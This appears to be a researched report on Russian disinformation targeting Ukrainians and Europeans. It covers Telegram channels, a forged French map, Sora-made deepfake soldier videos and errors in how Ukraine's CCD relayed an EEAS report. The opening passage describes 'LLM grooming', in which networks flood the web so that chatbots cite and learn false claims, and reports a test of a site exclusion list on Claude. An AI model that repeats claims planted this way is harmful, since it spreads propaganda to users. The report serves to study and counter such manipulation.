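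GDI tested an exclusion list of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely changed. It was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, which GDI considers too few to show a difference. One likely reason the list didn't help more is that the same claims also appear on sites it doesn't include, which is hard to avoid when whole networks exist to copy them.

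After the Demos study, Mistral said that it took disinformation extremely seriously, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT cited its sources openly and that it was working to detect covert influence campaigns. Neither statement includes figures showing whether these efforts work. An EU official, Chiara Zannini, has called on AI companies to cooperate in detecting LLM grooming, according to MLex's *Cooperate to detect ‘LLM grooming,’ EU official tells AI companies*.

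The systematic assessment that the EEAS and CCD called for in June 2026 is still incomplete. Greene and Shapiro, as well as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, have done part of it by measuring what chatbots say and cite. The network's effect on training is much harder to isolate. Researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's articles and one without, and compare their answers. They can do this with small models, but only the companies that make the most widely used chatbots have the training data for them.

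## Telegram channels, fabricated documents and synthetic videos aimed at Ukrainians

Portal Kombat's websites have few readers, but Telegram gives Russian channels direct access to people in Ukraine. In a 2025 Ipsos survey cited by EEAS and CCD, 62% of Ukrainians treated Telegram as a news source. Ukraine blocks the websites of the Russian government and of state media such as TASS, RIA Novosti and RT, but their Telegram channels still open on Ukrainian phones, as do those of former president Dmitry Medvedev and foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova.

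The 62% figure doesn't show how many people read Russian channels, because President Zelenskyy, the armed forces and regional governors also post on Telegram, and many Ukrainians use it for air-raid warnings. EEAS and CCD found that Russia makes less use of its open channels to influence Ukrainians directly, partly because Ukrainians don't trust them. Anonymous channels are more useful, since they appear in the same app and don't look Russian. Russia has no such difficulty in the occupied territories, where its websites and channels are freely available and the occupation authorities block Ukrainian media.

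Ukraine has found it hard to close the anonymous channels. In June 2026 the member of parliament Fedir Venislavskyi said that fully blocking openly anti-Ukrainian channels was technically difficult and would need special equipment, according to Espreso's *Неможливо заблокувати антиукраїнські Telegram-канали* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Блокування Telegram в Україні* reports the police official Andriy Nebytov's argument that even a ban on the whole app would not stop hostile intelligence services from recruiting Ukrainians. His argument is weaker for propaganda, because a recruiter can continue a private conversation in another app, while an anonymous news channel would have to win back its subscribers.

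Telegram can also hide channels in particular countries, and has done so in the EU for some sanctioned Russian outlets. The disinformation researcher Iryna Subota found at least one blocked channel for only 16 of 27 outlets, according to InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026). In November 2026 the CCD said it had not yet managed to establish cooperation with Telegram, according to Ukrinform's *ЦПД поки не вдалося налагодити співпрацю з Telegram* (2026).

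### From the intelligence service to a "local" channel

After TASS or RIA Novosti reports an SVR accusation as news, the accusation reaches Ukrainians mainly through anonymous channels, which rewrite it, leave out the Russian source and often add a local detail. The EEAS and the CCD describe the SVR's role mainly in stories aimed at Europeans. The CCD found that in stories aimed at Ukrainians, the original claim may equally come from a ministry, an official's Telegram channel or a state news agency.

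Rezident and Legitimnyy are among the best-known anonymous channels. They claim to have inside sources in Ukrainian politics, so a Russian accusation can reappear there as gossip from Kyiv. In 2021, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) announced that it had linked them and two similar channels, Kartel and Spletnitsa, to the GRU's 85th Main Special Service Centre. Western governments hold the same unit responsible for the hacking group Fancy Bear. The age of the SBU's findings makes them weaker evidence of who writes the channels today.

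Other channels pose as local news services. The network Na samom dele ("In reality") has channels for Kharkiv, Zaporizhzhia, Kherson and other regions, much like Portal Kombat's ZOV outlets. It shares a contact bot with InfoDefense, a network whose volunteers translate Russian propaganda into many languages. Someone might subscribe to such a channel for news of shelling and power cuts and also receive its claims about the EU.

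Ukrainian regional fact-checkers tracked such claims from March to May 2026 in *«Відновлення Австро-Угорщини»* (2026), a monitoring report published by the EEAS. One of the most widespread was that EU countries would forcibly return Ukrainian men of conscription age. The fact-checkers found it in channels and groups for ten regions, as well as in national ones. No such decision existed, but the rumour exploited a real debate that was moving in a direction many Ukrainian men had reason to fear. On 26 June, the European Commission proposed restricting temporary protection for newly arrived men liable for military service.

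The same monitoring shows that channels in occupied Zaporizhzhia, which had no need to hide their source, openly cited the SVR when claiming that the EU was developing its own nuclear weapons. A channel posing as a Ukrainian news service would expose itself by doing the same.

### The forged French map

On 9 September 2025 Mash, a popular Russian Telegram channel close to the Kremlin, published a map dividing Ukraine into zones for foreign troops. Killnet, a Russian hacking group, had supposedly stolen the map from the French armed forces. According to the story, France, the United Kingdom, Poland and Romania would send up to 50,000 soldiers and divide Ukraine's land and resources among themselves. *Russian disinformation falsely claims Coalition of the Willing plans to 'occupy' Ukraine* (Jones, 2025) reports that the story also appeared on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

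According to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking organisation, the claim was that France would get minerals in the Zhytomyr, Kharkiv and Sumy regions and Britain would control major transport hubs. Poland and Romania would take land along their borders.

The forgers chose a subject that was already in the news. Five days earlier, the "Coalition of the Willing", a group of countries supporting Ukraine, had met in Paris, where 26 of them offered to contribute to a force to deter Russia after a ceasefire. Veridica's *DISINFORMATION* notes that the SVR had previously claimed the West would send about 100,000 "peacekeepers" who would actually occupy Ukraine. The map seemed to provide written proof of a similar plot.

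It contained many mistakes. A French government account on X pointed out that "Biélarus" is not the French name for Belarus, and that the title lacked the article "la". Russian has no articles, so Russian speakers often leave them out. The forgers also misspelled the name of General Thierry Burkhard, the officer supposedly responsible for the plan. StopFake noticed that most city names had Russian spellings, such as "Kharkov" and "Nikolaev", but "Bila Tserkva" had the Ukrainian spelling.

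The map showed Crimea as part of Russia, although France has never recognised the annexation and its official maps show the peninsula as Ukrainian. This is better evidence of fabrication than the spelling mistakes, which real officers also make. Poland had also repeatedly ruled out sending troops to Ukraine.

Killnet's involvement makes the story even less credible. In August 2025 the group published supposed Ukrainian documents that put the number of dead or missing Ukrainian soldiers at more than 1.7 million. Its main Telegram channel had changed hands in December 2023, and most of its original core team had left by the time the documents appeared. StopFake therefore suspects that the Kremlin uses Killnet's name to make forgeries look like leaks. This is plausible, but nobody has shown who drew the map. Mash is the first known publisher, but it may have received the map from someone else.

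The EEAS reproduces the map as an example of the fabrications that unattributed Telegram channels spread about Ukraine, and does not mention any use of AI. Making the map did not require AI, since anyone with an image editor could have coloured in the zones. Someone later used AI to turn the accusation into a synthetic video resembling a news report, but the story had already spread by then.

### Real maps, real quotations and false experts

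EEAS and CCD call the manipulative use of maps "mapaganda". Operators use maps that exaggerate Russian gains, move the front line or show parts of Ukraine under foreign control. Readers tend to assume that a map is carefully made, and few can check the current front line. One Telegram post used a map to claim that the head of an association of Polish-language teachers in Volyn, in western Ukraine, was distributing materials that showed the region as part of Poland.

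A quotation taken out of context is harder to expose than a forged map because the words may be genuine. Operators combined Zelenskyy's statement that EU membership was important to Ukraine with a remark by Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, that the country would have to meet all the conditions. Every candidate has to meet them, but the operators presented the two statements as proof that the "honeymoon period" of Western support was over.

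Other channels changed the meaning of statements more crudely. One for readers in Odesa claimed that the Czech president, Petr Pavel, had suggested that Russia attack the Baltic states to test NATO. Pavel had warned in an interview that Russia might take limited military action there if the United States and the EU grew weaker. Several channels also reported that EU countries had only ten days of jet fuel left. Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, had spoken of about six weeks, and only under certain crisis scenarios.

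Pseudo-experts can make such claims sound like independent analysis. The CCD names Oleksii Arestovych, a former adviser in Zelenskyy's office; Diana Panchenko, a former television presenter; and Anatolii Sharii, a blogger. Some Ukrainians find them more persuasive than a Russian official because they speak as critics from within Ukrainian society.

The regional fact-checkers give the example of Ostap Stakhiv, a blogger they regard as pro-Russian. He cited an interview with Belgium's military chief, Frederik Vansina, to argue that the EU wanted to prolong the war for its own safety. Vansina had said that Europe needed to strengthen its defences by 2030 and that Ukrainians' courage was giving it time. Europe can benefit from that time without wanting the war to continue, so Stakhiv's conclusion doesn't follow. But the interview was real, and a Ukrainian could reasonably find the remark troubling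 without any Russian influence.

### What 1.39 billion views can show

The CCD found 244,000 publications on EU accession between January 2025 and May 2026. They had 1.39 billion views, an average of about 5,700 each. The 2,660 sources that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour were active on Telegram, VKontakte, X, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, Threads and websites.

EEAS and CCD do not say how many of the publications or views came from those 2,660 sources. The 1.39 billion figure therefore measures attention to the whole topic, and Russian manipulation accounts for an unknown part of it. The two bodies also do not give the total number of sources, so readers cannot tell whether 2,660 is a large share.

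A view means roughly that an app displayed an item to an account, and each platform has its own rules for counting. One person may generate many views, and a bot may generate thousands. On Telegram, a forwarded post shows the original's view count, so a tool that adds up the numbers on every copy could count the same views several times. EEAS and CCD don't explain how their tool deals with this.

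The total also looks smaller per person. If 30 million people had accounted for all 1.39 billion views, each would have seen about 46 items in 17 months, or fewer than three a month. Some people probably saw several a day and others none. Many viewers may have been outside Ukraine, especially on VKontakte, which Ukraine blocks.

View counts are still useful for comparing posts on the same platform, provided bots haven't inflated the counts. They also show that people could still find the material. InternetUA makes this point about RT, whose new account on X received about 6 million views in its first five days in June 2026. Those views showed that RT was still available in Europe despite sanctions, though not that it had changed anyone's mind.

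### Weeping and surrendering soldiers

Russia's best-known early deepfake of the war was aimed at Ukrainian soldiers. On 16 March 2022, hackers posted a video on a Ukrainian news site that appeared to show Zelenskyy announcing his resignation and telling the army to surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). The video was poorly made, and Zelenskyy could deny it himself. When a fake video shows an unknown soldier instead, nobody can come forward to deny the words.

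In early November 2025, during the battle for the city of Pokrovsk, dozens of such videos appeared on social media. Some showed conscripts crying on their way to the front, and others showed whole groups surrendering. In the most widely shared video, a young man in the back of a military vehicle begged for help and said he was only 23.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) used a facial recognition search to identify his face as that of Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer with more than 1.3 million followers on Twitch. Several other clips used the face of Aleksei Gubanov, a streamer who opposes Putin and lives in New York. Gubanov said someone had made them without his consent. Ivanov did not answer DW's questions, and it remains unclear whether he was involved.

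DW also pointed out that the helmet fitted badly and that Ukraine doesn't conscript men under 25. The soldier's age is evidence against his story, but it doesn't show that the video was AI-generated, since an actor could have told the same lie. The match with Ivanov's face is much stronger evidence that this was not a Ukrainian conscript. Some videos from the same source carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and in one of them the soldier cried tears of blood. According to Euronews (2025), the detection company Sensity AI concluded that the account's videos came from Sora and that someone had removed the watermark from some of them.

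The surrender videos contained similar clues. On 5 November, a post on X claimed that thousands of Ukrainians were surrendering in Pokrovsk. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, found an AI generator's watermark on the clips. AFP noted that in another video, a soldier with a cast on his leg walked without difficulty past a floating stretcher. Prothom Alo carried the AFP report as *As Ukraine battles for key city, pro-Russian accounts wage AI war*.

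Other videos had few visible faults. NBC News' *As war with Russia drags on, ultrarealistic AI videos attempt to portray* examined 21 of them. At least half had a Sora logo, and the rest had only small errors in uniforms and helmets. The soldiers spoke Ukrainian in just eight. Many real Ukrainian soldiers speak Russian, so the absence of Ukrainian is a weak warning sign, though NBC treats it as an obvious one for Ukrainians.

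NBC's journalists made similar videos with Sora. In a separate test, NewsGuard got the program to produce realistic videos for 16 of 20 false claims. OpenAI prohibits deceptive use and puts a moving watermark on downloaded videos, but other apps can hide the watermark. Making the videos therefore took very little skill, which makes it harder to narrow down who was responsible.

#### Reach and intended audience

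The clip of the 23-year-old had at least 1.8 million views on one Hungarian X account, and DW found it in a dozen languages. It seems to have come from a TikTok account called @fantomoko. Most of the account's videos had a few thousand views, but the most popular had more than 2.1 million. The Kyiv Independent took a screenshot of the account for *AI soldiers* on 4 November, but the account had disappeared by the time Euronews reported on it three days later.

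By then others had copied the videos. TikTok removed all those that NBC could connect to a username, but copies stayed up on X and Facebook. YouTube closed one channel and left two other videos online, labelled as AI-generated. A year later, in November 2026, Factcheck.bg found the video of the crying conscript circulating again in Bulgaria.

Ukrainians may not have been the main audience for the surrender videos. According to RBC-Ukraine, the CCD said that most of them had foreign-language captions and that the accounts showed signs of belonging to a network created for foreigners. The videos' purpose abroad was to make military aid seem pointless. The CCD thought that in Ukraine they were meant to demoralise people and make the situation at the front look catastrophic.

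Many viewers believed the videos. Gubanov saw many comments expressing sympathy for the supposed soldiers and anger at Ukraine's leaders. But there was no sign of a general collapse in morale. In a survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that NBC cites, 62% of Ukrainians said they were willing to endure the war for as long as it took. The videos may still have affected people who were already exhausted, or the families of conscripts.

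#### Who made them?

Nobody has publicly identified the owner of @fantomoko, and NBC could not establish who had made or posted the videos it examined. The CCD found that a coordinated network of accounts spread the videos, but those accounts may not belong to the people who made them.

Some of the people who made these videos may not have been working for Russia, since emotional videos attract viewers and a popular account can earn money. Detector Media found humorous Sora clips that mocked mobilisation, including one in which soldiers handed draft notices to infants. Myth Detector's *How Sora-Generated Videos Are Used to Discredit Ukrainian Soldiers* describes an uploader who stated that a video of wounded soldiers leaving Pokrovsk was AI-generated. A Russian network that reposts such a clip without that disclosure is manipulating its audience, even though the uploader may not have been.

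### Cases from 2026

The videos of 2026 include some that were clearly meant for Ukrainians. The Ukrainian news outlet Hromadske investigated three with help from two analysis companies, LetsData and Molfar, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026):

| Date | Platform | Supposed speaker | Message | Views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | TikTok | Soldier | Zelenskyy won't stop the war until nobody is left | 425,000 |
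| 1 May | TikTok | Rabbi | Draft dodgers should lose their citizenship, and Ukraine belongs to "us, real Ukrainians" | 557,000 |
| 7 May | Facebook | Soldier | Soldiers make sacrifices while politicians build houses on the French Riviera | 915,000 |

Molfar lists several signs of such fakes, including unnatural blinking, speech that doesn't match the lips, and speakers without a name or unit. The visual signs will become less useful as generators improve. A missing name is also poor evidence, because real soldiers often hide their identity for safety. Molfar also lists dozens of new accounts posting the same video at once and empty accounts leaving similar comments within hours. These signs are more durable, and they reveal coordination whether or not the video is synthetic. They don't show who is coordinating the accounts, and the investigation attributes the videos to Russia but doesn't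 name an operator.

In April 2026 Sensity described a larger collection of more than 1,000 similar videos and identified a core set of 60 that had been manipulated with AI, according to *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026). New or anonymous accounts usually posted the videos on TikTok or Telegram, other accounts copied the successful ones to larger platforms, and Russian military bloggers or Portal Kombat then picked them up. When the CCD passed on the findings, Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* quoted it as mentioning "more than 1,000 synthetic videos", without the figure of 60. Sensity sells detection software, so it benefits from alarm about deepfakes, but it described the findings more carefully than the CCD did.

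Some of the 60 videos combined real footage with AI-generated elements, which makes detection harder. This also creates a problem for Ukraine, because real soldiers post videos complaining about their commanders, and genuine complaints become easier to dismiss as fake as the number of fakes grows.

Fabricated videos have also targeted politicians and particular military units. NewsGuard found deepfakes on pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in which two Ukrainian members of parliament seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. The videos drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). In November the CCD exposed an AI-generated "confession" by a supposed soldier of the 104th Territorial Defence Brigade, according to UNN's *россияне выдумали "признание" бойца 104-й бригады ТрО* (2026).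 Naming a real brigade makes a video more believable, but it also lets journalists check the claim with the brigade.

#### Fake victories by the Russian army

The most direct evidence of who is responsible concerns videos of Russian advances that never happened. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026), written for the US-based Institute for the Study of War (ISW), found that Russian sources were using AI-generated videos to claim places their army hadn't taken. According to NV's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that Russian military units themselves were doing this.

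In one case, on 15 November, a Russian military blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka, a city in the Donetsk region, and credited the 3rd Army Corps. Katola (2026) notes in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* that ISW had already linked that corps to suspected fakes.

These videos serve much the same purpose as maps that exaggerate Russian gains, but they may also deceive people other than Ukrainians. In December, ISW said the Russian command had reportedly dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-manipulated videos as proof of advances, according to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). If so, at least some of the fakes began as an officer's lie to his superiors. They could still become propaganda once bloggers published them, even if no one in Moscow had planned a campaign.

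### Why the EEAS report leaves out the soldier videos

The videos from Pokrovsk fall within the period covered by the EEAS's 2026 report, but the EEAS does not mention them in its findings for the year, its page on Ukraine or its discussion of AI. The 147 incidents involving AI may include some of them, but outsiders can't check without a list of incidents.

The omission is consistent with the EEAS's focus on tracking known operations, such as Overload and Storm-1516, since nobody has connected the soldier videos to any of them. The EEAS's data also comes mostly from X, while the soldier videos generally started on TikTok or YouTube. The EEAS does report on hundreds of anonymous TikTok accounts before the Czech election. But analysts know in advance when and where an election will take place, whereas the soldier videos appeared within days of a change at the front.

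The definition of an incident may have been another obstacle, because it requires an intent to deceive. Intent is hard to show when the original account has vanished and its owner could have been a propagandist or someone looking for views.

The EEAS concluded that AI material had little overall impact, but it left out the soldier videos, which had millions of views and which many people took for real. Its conclusion may be right for most of the material it collected, but it is a poor guide to what anonymous accounts can achieve with a good video generator and a frightening subject.

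## How Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation relayed the report

Three days after the EEAS published its report, the Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD) summarised it on Telegram, and Ukrainian news agencies carried the summary. The main figures were right, but the agencies' versions left out China and the EEAS's view that AI material had little impact, and they included a claim about Russian spending that the EEAS's figures don't support. Officials and journalists then made further mistakes, at least one of which probably came from the summary's wording.

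### A state body with two jobs

President Zelenskyy put the decision to create the CCD into effect by decree on 19 March 2021 and appointed Polina Lysenko as its first head two weeks later. Andriy Yermak, then head of the president's office, told Interfax-Ukraine that the centre would analyse "hybrid information threats" and coordinate the work of state agencies and civil society against disinformation and enemy propaganda (*Polina Lysenko appointed head of Center for Countering Disinformation*, 2021).

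By May 2025 the centre had identified 21,335 "information threats", or about 14 a day, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025). The Council doesn't define a threat, and a single post may have counted as one, so this figure can't be compared with the 540 incidents the EEAS recorded in a year.

The CCD's *Щодо підсумків роботи за 2023 рік Центру протидії дезінформації РНБО України*, a presentation of its results for 2023, describes a Telegram bot that automatically receives material from the monitoring team's database. Staff use the bot to share information with each other, and it alerts senior officials to incidents that need special attention.

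The CCD posts for the public on Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Viber, YouTube and its own website. It also works with European and American bloggers, who have up to 10 million subscribers, and with Ukrainian influencers, some of whom make content for children. The Council says the centre cooperates with Meta, Google and TikTok against disinformation. It also says the centre works with all of Ukraine's special services and has run successful projects with Defence Intelligence, the military intelligence agency.

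Andriy Kovalenko headed the CCD both when it summarised the March report and when it co-wrote the June study. He was a PR consultant and had been the centre's deputy head, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Zelenskyy appoints Kovalenko head of Center for Countering Disinformation at NSDC*. Zelenskyy appointed him in January 2024, after a decree allowed members of the military to hold the post, according to Censor.NET's *Andrii Kovalenko becomes new head of Center for Countering Disinformation*. The Ukrainian news site Holovne v Ukraini reported that Kovalenko announced in September 2026 that he had resigned and planned to keep working on national security and the information war with Russia. Anait Khoperiia has been acting head since 1 October. She is a lawyer who joined the centre in June 2021 to manage its international cooperation, according to the National Security and Defense Council.

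As head of the CCD, Kovalenko regularly commented on the fighting as well as on disinformation. According to headlines from May and June 2026 on the website of 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, he announced the destruction of the Chonhar bridge, which connects Crimea with the mainland, and said that Ukraine had thwarted Russia's original plan for a spring and summer offensive. A country at war needs people to do this, but the official responsible for analysing enemy propaganda was also speaking for the government about the war, which is a good reason to check the CCD's statements against their sources.

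Critics have also objected to the CCD's published July 2022 list of foreign public figures who, in the centre's view, promoted narratives in line with Russian propaganda. The list included the American political scientist John Mearsheimer and the US senator Rand Paul. The objection is strong, because quoting a professor's views shows neither the coordination nor the intent to deceive that the EEAS's definition requires.

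The CCD has since taken a better position, calling in its part of the joint study with the EEAS for a clear distinction between legitimate criticism of reforms and coordinated manipulation. Kyrylo Budanov writes in his foreword that Ukraine must stay open to constructive criticism so that its response is a shield and not censorship. Neither text mentions the 2022 list. Budanov is also not an independent judge of the CCD, since he ran Defence Intelligence, one of its partners, until January 2026.

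### The summary compared with the report

Kohanets's article for the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows*, dates the CCD's statement to 20 March. UNN quoted the statement at length. Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine among main targets of information attacks using AI elements* has a very similar version and includes the CCD's own graphic. Because the two agencies' versions match so closely, they are probably reliable on what the CCD wrote. Either agency may have shortened the post, however, so their versions are less reliable evidence of what the CCD left out.

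| Subject | EEAS report | CCD summary, as the agencies carried it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in 2025 | 540 | 540 | None |
| Incidents with AI | 147 | 147 | None |
| Incidents targeting Ukraine | 112 | 112 | None |
| Russia's share | 29% | About 30% | Rounded up |
| Growth in AI incidents | From 41 to 147, about 3.6 times as many | Three times | Rounded down |
| Who has adopted AI | Russian and Chinese actors | Russian actors | China missing |
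| Unattributed incidents | Signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure | A "gray area" that may be largely Russian | China missing |
| Outlook for 2026 | Russian activity likely to intensify, reliance on AI to continue | AI operations will grow | Two forecasts merged |
| Russian spending | About €1.56 billion for state-controlled media in 2026 | "Billions of euros" on such operations | Unsupported |
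| Russia's rank | Most of the attributed incidents in a selective sample | The world's largest source of disinformation campaigns | Goes beyond the data |
| Effect of AI material | Mostly low quality, with limited impact | Not mentioned | Missing |
| Limits of the sample | Selective, not representative | Not mentioned | Missing |

The rounding is harmless. It slightly overstates Russia's share and noticeably understates the growth in AI use, so it isn't evidence that the CCD was trying to exaggerate.

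Leaving out China is understandable in a post for Ukrainians, who have much more to fear from Russia, but the summary presents the narrower statements as the EEAS's own. UNN says the report emphasises that "Russian actors have fully mastered AI tools", whereas the EEAS wrote that Russian and Chinese actors had "fully embedded" such tools in their operations. Embedding a tool means using it routinely, which doesn't require the skill that "mastered" implies, and the EEAS thought much of the resulting material was poor. Some of this difference may come from translating the English report into Ukrainian and the summary back into English.

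The change to the unattributed incidents matters more because they make up almost two thirds of the total. According to the summary, the EEAS noted that a substantial part of this "gray area" might be connected with Russian networks. The CCD is probably right that many are Russian, since Storm-1516 and Overload seem to be among them. But the EEAS didn't say how many pointed to Russia and how many to China, so the CCD should have presented this inference as its own.

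The claim that Russia is the world's largest source of disinformation campaigns has a similar weakness, because the EEAS mainly monitors Russia and China and can't rank them against every other government.

#### What the summary left out

The EEAS gives the figure of 147 on the same page as its finding that most AI material was of low quality and had limited impact, so anyone who took the number from that page could have seen the finding. The EEAS is also partly responsible, because its executive summary describes AI as a routine, cost-effective and scalable tool without mentioning that the results were often poor. The warning about the sample is harder to miss because it is printed directly below the executive summary.

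A Telegram warning that Russia uses AI is useful even without the qualifications, but an exaggerated idea of Russian skill can do some harm. In November 2026 Khoperiia warned about fake videos that use the faces or voices of well-known journalists to spread invented statements about mobilisation or payments from international organisations. Even after a correction, she said, some people may begin to doubt the journalists' genuine appearances, InternetUA reported. Ukrainians who believe that Russia has "fully mastered" AI have more reason for such doubts than those who know that many of the fakes are easy to recognise, which the Center could have added to its summary in one sentence.

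### Where "billions of euros" may have come from

The CCD ends its summary by stating that, according to EU estimates, Russia spends billions of euros on "such operations". The agencies' versions of the summary don't identify those estimates.

The closest figure in the EEAS's account of Russia is the budget for state-controlled media, which is set to reach 146.3 billion roubles (about €1.56 billion) in 2026. The EEAS says this is 7% more than in 2025, so the 2025 budget must have been about 137 billion roubles, or €1.46 billion at the same exchange rate. Neither budget reaches €2 billion, but together they come to about €3 billion, so "billions" would be correct for spending over several years.

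Even then, the money is for state-controlled media, not for "such operations". It includes broadcasting for Russians, much of which has nothing to do with deceiving foreigners, and probably leaves out most of the covert work, such as the Social Design Agency's contracts or the servers that Russian military intelligence allegedly paid for on behalf of Storm-1516. Russia could therefore be spending more or less than this budget on information manipulation.

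The CCD may have had a different EU document in mind, or someone may have confused roubles with euros. The true total may also be billions of euros a year. But the March report doesn't establish this, and a reader who finds the claim at the end of a summary of that report will assume it does.

### How the figures changed as others repeated them

On 25 March the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine published its own summary, stating that all 540 incidents had involved AI, three times the 180 of the year before. The EEAS recorded 41 AI incidents in 2024, and its previous report covered 505 incidents in all, so the figure of 180 matches neither.

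However, 180 is exactly one third of 540. UNN's version of the CCD summary lists 540 cases of manipulation, 147 with AI, "three times more than last year". A hurried reader could easily apply "three times more" to the 540 cases and divide by three to get the previous year's figure. Someone working from the EEAS's increase of 259% would have got about 150. The mistake therefore probably came from a text that called the increase threefold, though not necessarily the CCD's. The intelligence service must also have used other material, because it gives details missing from the news agencies' versions of the CCD summary, such as the number of organisations targeted.

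Some of those details are also wrong or doubtful. The service counts more than 100 political leaders among the targets. The EEAS counted nearly 140 individuals and placed 66% of them in politics, which makes about 92, and not all of those were leaders. The service says that France "leads" with 107 incidents, just after giving Ukraine 112. It also describes a move from large campaigns to sustained, "low-intensity" influence, whereas the EEAS wrote that attacks had increased in frequency and intensity. The move to low-intensity influence may be the service's own assessment, but the service doesn't separate its views from the EEAS's.

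The same figures, including the 540 AI incidents, the 180 of the previous year and France in the lead, then appeared in the Odessa Journal's *EU warns of rising foreign information attacks, focus on Ukraine and NATO*. The wording is nearly identical to the intelligence service's, but the article mentions only the EEAS. One text was almost certainly copied from the other, or both from a third, but a reader who found the two might conclude that a newspaper had confirmed the service's figures.

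Other retellings came through the broadcaster UATV. 112.ua's *540 Russian Info-Manipulation Cases Recorded by EU* credits UATV and quotes the CCD, so the EEAS's findings had passed through at least two other organisations before they reached the site. Its headline attributes all 540 incidents to Russia, but the article says that only about 30% are directly tied to Russia. The CCD's summary attributed the spending claim to "EU estimates", but 112.ua attributes it to "available data", a source readers cannot look up. The article also says that AI makes disinformation campaigns more effective, which is roughly the opposite of what the EEAS found for most of the year's AI material. The writer could not have learned this from the CCD's summary, at least as the agencies carried it.

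Kohanets seems to have consulted the EEAS report as well as the CCD's statement. The article mentions the 10,500 channels, gives the share of incidents with AI and includes the Chinese actors. But it says that "among attributed cases" 29% were linked to Russia and 6% to China. Those are shares of all 540 incidents, and Russia's share of the attributed ones is over 80%. The caption to the article's chart gives the figures correctly. The error makes Russia's role look much smaller than it was, so carelessness explains it better than a wish to alarm readers.

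Kohanets also quotes an EEAS sentence inexactly, with "fully implemented" where the original has "fully embedded". The meaning is nearly the same, and the change most likely came from translating the sentence into Ukrainian and back into English.

Media outside Ukraine also made mistakes. On the day of publication, Polskie Radio's *Social network X is the main channel of disinformation against the EU* (2026) led with the finding that 88% of the recorded content was on X, but that figure covers content about more than 100 countries, not only the EU.

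Anyone who opens the EEAS report can easily find most of these errors. But the report is long and in English, and many Ukrainians will only see a few sentences about it. The CCD could have helped them by linking each figure to its page in the report and labeling its own conclusions as its own.

### From relaying findings to writing them

The CCD regularly passes on foreign researchers' findings, as it did in the March summary. It also relayed NewsGuard's conclusions about Russian attacks on American audiences, which Ukrainian News Agency reported in *Russia intensifies information attacks against US using AI*, and Sensity's study of fake soldier videos, which Ukrinform then reported. The centre publishes its own counts too, such as the 191 Russian operations with AI content in Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*.

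The CCD became the EEAS's co-author in their joint study of June 2026. It supplied evidence the EEAS would have found hard to collect, including the map of the ZOV network, the contact bot shared by two Telegram networks, and monitoring data on Ukrainian audiences. This evidence helps make up for the EEAS's thin coverage of Telegram.

The EEAS contributed its investigations of incidents aimed at audiences in the EU and a framework for describing them. The CCD's part sorts channels into the EEAS's four layers and analyses techniques, whereas the CCD's public posts more often report a single fake or a total number of views. The CCD's part is also more careful about attribution than the March summary was. For example, it says that Portal Kombat has no formal attribution, rather than simply calling the network Russian.

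The study also includes two qualifications missing from the March summary. Its note on method repeats the EEAS's warning about the sample and extends it to the CCD's data. In its half of the study, the EEAS also notes that Russian operations using AI put volume before quality.

The study mostly places the two institutions' findings side by side and compares the themes, without combining their data. It calls for more structured and standardised exchanges about the channels, techniques and people involved. If the CCD recorded its Telegram cases in the format that the EEAS uses for incidents, analysts could search both collections together and see which channels appear in each.

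Joint authorship also makes the two institutions less useful as checks on each other. In March a reader could compare the CCD's summary with an original that the CCD had not written. If the CCD now cites the joint study, it is partly citing itself, and a reader who treats the CCD and the EEAS as independent sources counts the same work twice. Both institutions also want Ukraine to join the EU, which the study calls "a strategic security imperative". This shared goal doesn't weaken their evidence of fake accounts, but it matters when they judge whether a critic of accession is part of a Russian operation.

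The EU's delegation in Ukraine also supports a regional network of journalists and independent media outside the Ukrainian government. The EEAS's *Quarterly Monitoring Report on Pro-Russian Disinformation Targeting EU–Ukraine Relations* (2026) draws on this network's monitoring. Its members can check claims in their own regions without going through the CCD, though they too depend on EU support and publish through the EEAS.
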